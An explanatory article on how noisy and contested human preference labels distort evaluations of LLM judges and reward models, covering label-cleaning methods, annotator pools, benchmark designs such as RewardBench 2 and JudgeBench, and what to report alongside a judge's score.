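The second judge is better wherever the choice matters, but scores 9 points lower. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* shows how this can happen when annotators must choose one answer even if they think several are reasonable. It tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. Standard validation selected a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

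Disagreement between annotators can help to identify such items. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, introduced UPHELD, a collection of dialogues by professional writers. Models suggested the next turn in each dialogue, and five people rated every suggestion. The researchers then checked how often a judge matched the most common human rating:

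| People who gave the same rating | Judge giving a yes/no verdict | Judge using a five-point scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 of 5 | 75.5% | 34% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% |
| All 5 | 93% | 63% |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of difficulty, but the labels are also less certain on items where people disagree. If 20% of the labels in the first group were wrong, a judge that was right 93% of the time on every item would score about 75.5% on that group. The table therefore doesn't show whether a low score comes from the judge's errors or from wrong labels. It also covers ratings of single suggestions, not choices between two replies.

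Either way, the mix of items affects the score. A yes/no judge with these results would score about 90% on a test where 80% of items are unanimous and 20% come from the first group, and 79% if the proportions were reversed. Comparing judges tested on different benchmarks could easily put the worse one ahead.

Contested items can also make a judge look better than people. If Ana and Ben chose different replies on every pair in a set, their agreement on that set is zero by construction. A third person or judge who picks a winner for each pair must match one of them every time, so the average of the third party's agreement rates with Ana and Ben is 50%, even if the picks are made by tossing a coin.

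He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in studies of software. GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people at judging the content of code summaries that had divided the raters. When the researchers put a human rater in the model's place and used the other raters to select the contested items, that rater showed the same apparent advantage. Overall, the best judge scored below a comparable human baseline in all three collections.

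### Uses that rely on each label

A leaderboard averages over many labels, so some errors cancel out. Reward-model training and tests of judges use each label separately. In a test of judges, if one label wrongly favors model A and another wrongly favors its opponent, the errors don't cancel, because a judge that was right both times loses two points. Jha expects the choice of annotator pool to matter wherever labels are used separately, but tested only the effect on judges.

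All three of Jha's judges agreed more often with crowdworkers than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Qwen3.6-27B scored higher than Gemma-4-26B-A4B on crowd labels (47.9% vs. 46.9%) but lower on expert labels (42.7% vs. 43.2%). Both leads are too small to be reliable, and the two judges were scored on slightly different comparisons.

The way Jha ran the judges had larger effects. Swapping the order of the two replies reversed the judges' verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of comparisons. When one judge answered 500 comparisons both with a single symbol and in JSON, a structured data format, its two answers matched only 47.2% of the time. The change of format moved 146 verdicts from the first reply to the second and only 3 the other way. Adding the JSON text around the answer in advance restored almost all the original verdicts, so the extra text itself seems to have affected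 the judge's choices.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the gap between the pools, because reversed verdicts can partly cancel out in an agreement rate. But they are large enough that two judges run with different formats or reply orders can't be ranked fairly. How often judges reverse their verdicts also depends on the benchmark. When Norman and colleagues moved from MT-Bench to the harder JudgeBench, three of 16 judges reversed their verdicts at least 2.4 times as often, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more consistent.

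If several judges all reject a label, it is tempting to conclude that the label is wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, shows why this is weaker evidence than it seems. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another on 1,000 items, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per item. The models tended to make mistakes on the same items, with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula turns this into a number of effectively independent votes:

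effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges' errors had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel was still more reliable when it was unanimous than when the judges disagreed, where it was wrong on 37% of items. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers that most people didn't choose.

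The panel did no better on preference data. On RewardBench, Kohli estimated that the panel had 2.0 effective votes. Its majority was right on 92.7% of items, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

Suppose 20% of a dataset's labels are wrong and each judge is right 80% of the time. If nine independent judges all reject a label, it is almost certainly wrong. But if the judges' errors overlap so much that their nine votes are worth only two independent ones, the chance that the label is wrong drops to 80%, so one in five rejected labels would be correct. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve this problem. In Kohli's main test, each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

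## Can the labels be repaired, and what do newer benchmarks use instead?

OpenAssistant never released its votes, so researchers can't repair its labels by recounting them. They can instead search for labels that look wrong, pay people for new ones, or build a test that doesn't depend on anyone's preference.

### Flagging suspicious labels

The cheapest way to find wrong labels is with software. Cleanlab, an open-source tool, checks each label using a classifier trained on the rest of the dataset. Suppose the classifier gives replies labelled "good" a 70% chance of being good, on average. If it gives a reply labelled "bad" an 85% chance, Cleanlab flags the label because the reply scores above that average.

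Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab on five datasets and treated the share of flagged items as an estimate of the noise:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
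| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The labels mean different things in different datasets, so the last column is not a list of error rates. HelpSteer's annotators rated each reply on its own, while an HH-RLHF label shows only which of two replies the annotator preferred. HH-RLHF's training set has 160,800 pairs, and the table counts exactly twice as many items, so Pan and colleagues apparently labelled each reply separately as a winner or a loser. The classifier would then never see the competing reply, and a good reply that lost to an excellent one would look mislabelled even though the annotator chose correctly.

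The 48% figure for the Stanford set may reflect the classifier more than the labels. If a classifier can't separate winners from losers, its predictions are unrelated to the labels, and Cleanlab will flag about half the labels. The same Reddit comment can also appear in several pairs, winning one and losing another. A method that labels each comment on its own has to count one of those results as wrong.

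A low rate doesn't prove that the labels are good either. If most annotators believe confident falsehoods, the classifier learns to predict their choices and flags the labels of the few people who checked the facts. It also treats minority tastes as likely errors, such as a considered choice of the shorter reply when 70% of annotators favor longer ones. Pan and colleagues do not report having people check the flagged items, so we don't know how many were errors.

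Their own training method ignores items whose labels conflict with those of similar replies. It worked well after they reversed 20% of the labels at random, but they acknowledge that it could struggle if the noise resembles a genuine pattern, as shared errors do.

### Remove the pair or reverse the label?

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They cleaned four datasets with each method, trained the model Llama 3 8B on the results, and had a separate reward model score its replies. One of the best methods put each pair to a vote among six public reward models and treated the label as unreliable if more than half of them preferred the losing reply. The researchers then either removed the pair or reversed its label:

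| Dataset | Score without cleaning | Pairs removed | Labels reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the rejected pairs helped every time, but reversing their labels did harm on three of the four datasets. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the rejected pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. Reversing the label can't fix a poor prompt. Some of the rejected pairs were already labeled correctly.

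Part of the benefit may therefore come from better prompts. Another method kept the 6,000 prompts that covered the most topics and tasks, without using the labels. On HH-RLHF it raised the score to 6.72, a gain more than half as large as the one from voting.

The scores also favour cleaning by reward model, because a chatbot trained on data chosen by six reward models is likely to score well on a seventh. The six came from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, where *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Their votes probably overlap as much as those of Kohli's nine judges did. Yeh and Li point out that nobody has a list of the truly wrong labels, so they could not measure how many good ones each method throws away.

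That matters more for a benchmark than for training data. A developer who discards some good training pairs still has plenty left, but a benchmark that leaves out every pair on which reward models' rankings contradict the human label will give high scores to judges that resemble those reward models.

### Asking more people

Nvidia's HelpSteer used one annotator per reply. Its successor, HelpSteer2, used at least three, with an average of 3.41, drawn from about 1,000 people in the United States. Each annotator rated both replies to a prompt in succession, so that a much better reply would get a clearly higher rating. At least two people then reviewed every annotation. Wang and colleagues also removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because the annotators weren't qualified to judge them. OpenAssistant left that decision to each volunteer, telling reviewers to skip what they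 couldn't check.

With several votes per item, researchers can also give reliable annotators more weight. The standard way to do this is the 1979 method mentioned earlier, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene devised for doctors who disagreed about patients. Applied to preference labels, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority choice on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match these answers.
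3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to accurate annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Say the method concludes that Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cleo 60%. Ana picks reply A, and the other two pick B. If both replies were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1

So A is the better reply with a probability of 80%, although it lost the vote.

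This method works well if each pair has one right answer and annotators err independently. Neither assumption is safe for helpfulness. Someone who consistently prefers short replies will look inaccurate in a group that prefers long ones. If most annotators accept fluent falsehoods, the method will rate the only one who checks facts as unreliable and give that person's judgments less weight on every other pair too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses a related approach for AI judges, estimating their error rates together with the result, and it also depends on what counts as an error.

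### Letting people guide the models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI combined human and machine labelling on a far larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Their annotators first checked a small set of pairs under strict rules, which required them to use a search engine for factual questions and to have code run. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves.

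The researchers then trained a reward model and checked it against the human-checked pairs. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They retrieved fewer when the model was right but unsure, such as four if it gave the correct reply a 60% chance and one if it gave it 90%. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. After eight rounds the team had about a million pairs, and reward models trained on them helped to filter the rest.

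To see which part of the process mattered, Liu and colleagues repeated its first round with different kinds of labelling. Language models working alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3. In another experiment, they varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| No new annotation (starting point) | 71.0 | |
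| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on what a good reply needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and differences between the sets could account for up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real. Most crowdworkers do roughly the same task of reading the conversation and choosing a reply. The result suggests that time and tools for checking facts improve labels more than another quick opinion does.

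Reversing rejected labels worked for Liu and colleagues, but not in Yeh and Li's experiments. When Liu's team added reversed pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversal probably worked because people had guided the decision about which labels were wrong, although the two teams also trained different kinds of model.

### What disappears with the disagreements

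Many repairs end by dropping the pairs on which people still disagree. The drawback is easiest to see in a second set of labels for the HelpSteer2 replies, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025). Three to five annotators compared the replies in each pair on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could reject both replies but couldn't call a tie.

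The researchers filtered these scores the same way as the ratings. They kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three were more than two points apart. They then averaged the scores and dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw scores to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second.

If three annotators give −1, −1 and 1, the average is −0.33 and the pair is dropped. OpenAssistant would have treated the same 2-to-1 split as a win for the first reply. Dropping the pair is more honest than presenting it as a clear result, and it may well be the right choice for training.

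Removing the pairs that annotators disagree on makes a benchmark easier. If these pairs make up 30% of the test, a judge that is right on 65% of them and 95% of the rest scores 86%. Without them the same judge scores 95%, although it is no better. Filtering also removes the requests people disagree about, such as vague or sensitive ones and those where one person wants detail and another wants a short answer. These requests are common in ordinary use, and a judge tested only on agreed pairs may confidently favor one kind of answer to them with no effect on its score.

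### Why training tolerates noise

Developers have trained useful reward models on all these imperfect datasets. To test how much label noise training can withstand, Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained four models on each. The models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. Results were steadiest on UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena votes, where every model kept at least 92%.

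The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain this. If people prefer a certain kind of reply 80% of the time and 30% of the labels are then reversed at random, that kind of reply wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. The best-fitting difference in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but the preferred reply still has the higher score. The predictions of Shen and colleagues' models likewise moved toward 50% but mostly stayed on the correct side of it. On UltraFeedback, the noise made the predicted probabilities more realistic, because the models had been overconfident.

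A test can't average out its errors in this way. Each reversed label marks a correct verdict as wrong, so a perfect judge would score 70%.

This tolerance is weaker than the percentages suggest, because they are shares of peak accuracy and guessing already gives an accuracy of 50%. The lowest figure is 79%, for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. If that model's peak accuracy was 65%, for example, it fell to about 51%, barely better than guessing. Shen and colleagues reversed labels at random, so their results don't show how models respond to consistent errors. If annotators consistently reward confident falsehoods, a model will learn to do so too, and more data will only reinforce the error.

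### Better data that an old test can't detect

Wang and colleagues trained the same model, Llama 3 70B, on OpenAssistant and three other datasets, and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. Its Chat-Hard section contains pairs in which the worse reply is easily mistaken for the better one.

| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Four older preference test sets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAssistant | 91.3% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
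| HH-RLHF | 94.4% | 54.6% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer | 93.3% | 59.7% | 67.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3% | 80.3% | 66.5% |

On Chat-Hard, the model trained on OpenAssistant did little better than guessing, and the model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 21 points higher. On the older test sets, which consist largely of crowd labels, the HelpSteer2 model came last. Noise in those labels could hide much of its advantage. The older sets may also reflect preferences that HelpSteer2's annotators didn't share.

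Better labels account for only part of the 21-point difference, because HelpSteer2's replies came from newer and more varied models and its annotators gave five separate ratings. Still, the comparison shows that a low flag rate doesn't guarantee good data. Cleanlab flagged only 3.6% of HelpSteer, yet HelpSteer was no more useful than OpenAssistant on Chat-Hard.

### What newer benchmarks count as correct

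Benchmark designers have mostly stopped asking which reply a crowd preferred. The main designs differ in what makes a reply the right one:

| Benchmark | The correct reply is the one that... |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | earlier tests or the researchers marked as better, after a manual check |
| RewardBench 2 | passed a check designed for its subject, unlike three others |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, votes | a Chatbot Arena visitor chose |
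| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | matches an answer key or passes a test |
| JudgeBench | has the right answer to a hard question or working code |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | annotators preferred, with ties recorded |

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real chatbot users. Each item outside the ties section has one correct reply and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two replies.

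In the section on precise instructions, a program checks whether a reply obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u". In the maths section, the researchers took the most common answer among several models and then verified every item themselves. For the section on focus, they had models answer a slightly altered prompt, which produced replies that missed the point of the original. The researchers checked this procedure but not each item.

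Language models labelled the other two sections, factuality and safety. A reply could enter the factuality section only if two models gave the same verdict on its accuracy. In the safety section, GPT-4o applied written rules, which Malik and colleagues kept conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. The two sections contain half of the items but supply a third of the final score, because all six sections count equally. Hasty crowdworkers can't introduce errors into these labels, but the labels can still be wrong. If both models rate a false reply as accurate, a judge that makes the same mistake will gain a point.

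The sixth section deals with ties. It has 102 questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the gap between the right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Here are two invented reward models:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red | 5.0 | 9.0 |
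| Green | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Spread among right answers | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Gap between right and wrong | 3.6 | 1.0 |

Both models put brown last, but only Model 1 earns the extra credit, because Model 2 has a strong preference for red that no user asked for. A model scored against OpenAssistant's ranks could be rewarded for that preference.

### The same judges on different tests

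Liu and colleagues list scores for many judges on these benchmarks. PPE stands for Preference Proxy Evaluations:

| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE votes | PPE correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, with reversed pairs | 97.8 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 83.4 |

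Which judge scores higher can depend on the benchmark. INF-ORM, a reward model, beats GPT-4o by 10 points on JudgeBench but loses by 3.5 points on arena votes. It also loses on PPE's questions with checkable answers, so the difference between human preference and correctness doesn't fully explain the reversal.

Noisy labels should push scores together, and the arena votes in PPE fit that pattern. The eight older reward models in Liu and colleagues' list score within 5 points of each other on those votes, but are spread over 20 points on RewardBench 2. However, they are also only 4 points apart on PPE correctness, where the labels should be nearly free of noise, so some tests separate judges poorly for other reasons.

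These are scores from 2024 and 2025. By 2026, the original RewardBench could barely separate strong judges, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the best of Kohli's nine judges both at about 96%. For RewardBench 2, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) gives results for six models that were already old or small by then:

| Judge | Accuracy on the RewardBench 2 items it covered |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3 32B | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% |
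| Llama 4 Scout | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69% |

All six matched or exceeded the median of 174 specialised reward models. The figures aren't comparable with the previous table. GPT-4o mini is unlikely to be 14 points better than GPT-4o, so the items or how the models were asked must have differed. A stronger judge from late 2026 would presumably do better than any of these.

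JudgeBench scores depended heavily on whether a judge could reason before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 74.8% with little reasoning to 86.2% with a lot, and its score on coding reached 100%. More reasoning should help when the task is to work out the right answer, but it is less clear that it would help a judge predict which travel blog post people like.

### Scoring against all the votes

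Researchers who want to measure preference can keep annotators' disagreement in the labels and ask judges to predict it. Each judge gives the probability that a person will choose reply A over reply B, and the benchmark compares this with the share of people who chose A.

Take two pairs. On one, 55% of people prefer A, and on the other 95% do. Three invented judges make these predictions:

| Judge | Close pair (55%) | Clear pair (95%) | Winners named correctly | Average squared error |
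|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Well calibrated | 55% | 95% | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Always certain | 95% | 95% | 2 of 2 | 0.08 |
| Slightly off | 45% | 95% | 1 of 2 | 0.005 |

Pairwise accuracy ranks the third judge last, although its predictions match the voters much better than the second judge's do. Another common measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes false certainty even more heavily, because it grows without limit as the probability a judge assigns to a choice some people made approaches zero.

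Estimating the shares takes many votes per pair. Three people would be unanimous on the close pair 26% of the time, and with ten votes the measured share would typically be off by 16 points. But a benchmark can compare judges without estimating each share. If it scores predictions against single votes over thousands of pairs, the judge with the most accurate probabilities still has the best expected score. Chatbot Arena's votes would work for this, even though no two people judged the same pair.

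Vote shares describe an annotator pool more fully than a single winner does, but they contain the same mistakes. If 90% of annotators prefer a reply because they believe a false claim in it, a judge that predicts 90% has matched the votes perfectly but misjudged the reply.

### When one person accepts several answers

Vote shares also don't show whether individuals have a firm preference. If 60 people choose A and 40 choose B, all 100 may have firm views, or all 100 may think the replies are equally good and have picked one only because they had to. A judge that calls the replies equally good is wrong about everyone's view in the first case and right in the second.

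Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking people to mark every answer they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. The 100 people in the example would then give very different results:

| | Accept A | Accept B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone has a firm view | 60% | 40% |
| Everyone accepts both | 100% | 100% |

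Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't recover the response sets from forced choices alone, however many votes they collect, unless the task includes instructions for what to do when several answers seem right. For instance, the task could offer a tie option with clear instructions for using it. OpenAssistant's ranking task had no such option.

They tested the consequences with eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The toxicity result in the previous section came from an early version of this work. In the fuller version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's forced choices on toxicity best, and Mistral Small ranked seventh out of eight. When the researchers scored the judges against response sets instead, Mistral Small came first and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

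The judge models and the human raters handled borderline comments differently. When only one answer is allowed, a person may lean toward "not toxic" and a model toward "toxic". Forced choice counts this as a disagreement, although both would have marked both answers if allowed.

Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed a range of probabilities that a person who gave one answer would also have accepted the other, and took that range from the models' own behaviour. The 30% is therefore a result for one plausible set of assumptions, and none of the tasks involved judging which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. But the remedy needs little new data. In their simulations, collecting both kinds of answer for only 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for all of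 them. Where only forced choices exist, they recommend comparing the full distributions of votes, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the judge's.

### Cleaner labels for a narrower question

A benchmark with checkable answers avoids most of the problems described so far. Its labels don't depend on who the annotators were, and a strong judge can approach 100% accuracy. Malik and colleagues chose this approach partly because preference labels lead developers to optimize for somebody's subjective taste.

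HelpSteer2 offers some support for the idea that helpfulness depends mostly on correctness. Its helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.94 with correctness, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer, and at only 0.06 with verbosity. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly all replies are coherent, accuracy becomes the main difference between them.

This probably overstates the case. The same annotators gave both ratings, and a reply that does poorly on one measure tends to get lower ratings on others. The researchers had also removed the replies whose helpfulness annotators disagreed about most. And a correlation across all replies doesn't show which of two correct replies is more helpful. An accurate explanation of inflation may be useless to a five-year-old, and JudgeBench can't measure that.

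Checkable tests also favour subjects where answers are easy to verify, such as maths, code and rules about the letter "u", over harder-to-check ones such as advice about a difficult conversation with a colleague. A judge could do very well on these tests and still be poor at judging such advice, and developers who use it to train a chatbot would not find out from its score.

The sensible compromise is to report results on checkable answers and on human votes separately, as Preference Proxy Evaluations does, because a single average would hide conflicts between them. If a judge does well on checkable answers but badly on votes, researchers can read the disputed pairs to see whether the judge missed something people wanted or the voters missed an error.

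### What to report with a judge's score

A score against human labels is hard to interpret without knowing how the labels came about. Most of the necessary details fit in a short table. This one is for an invented test of 1,000 pairs:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Annotator pool | 60 paid crowdworkers in three countries, told to check facts, median of four minutes per pair |
| Votes per item | Three, with every vote published |
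| Ties | Allowed. 180 pairs ended in a tie, and the main score leaves them out |
| Pairs removed | 40, all with broken prompts and none because of disagreement |
| Reply order | Random for people, who chose the second reply 52% of the time. The judge saw both orders and changed 9% of its verdicts |
| Estimated ceiling | About 93% for a majority of three, based on 73% agreement between two annotators who both chose a winner |

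Reply order may affect human annotators as well as model judges. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favored the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether annotators remembered the later reply better or stronger models had written more of the second replies. Shuffling the replies and publishing the order would have shown which explanation was right.

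Anyone who reports the 93% ceiling should also state that it assumes annotators err independently and equally often on every pair. If their true agreement were anywhere from 70% to 76%, the ceiling would range from 91% to 95%, so a judge that scores 88% on this test would still have room to improve. If the labels had been single votes, the same assumptions would put the ceiling at 84%, and a score of 88% would be a reason to check whether the judge makes the same mistakes as the annotators.
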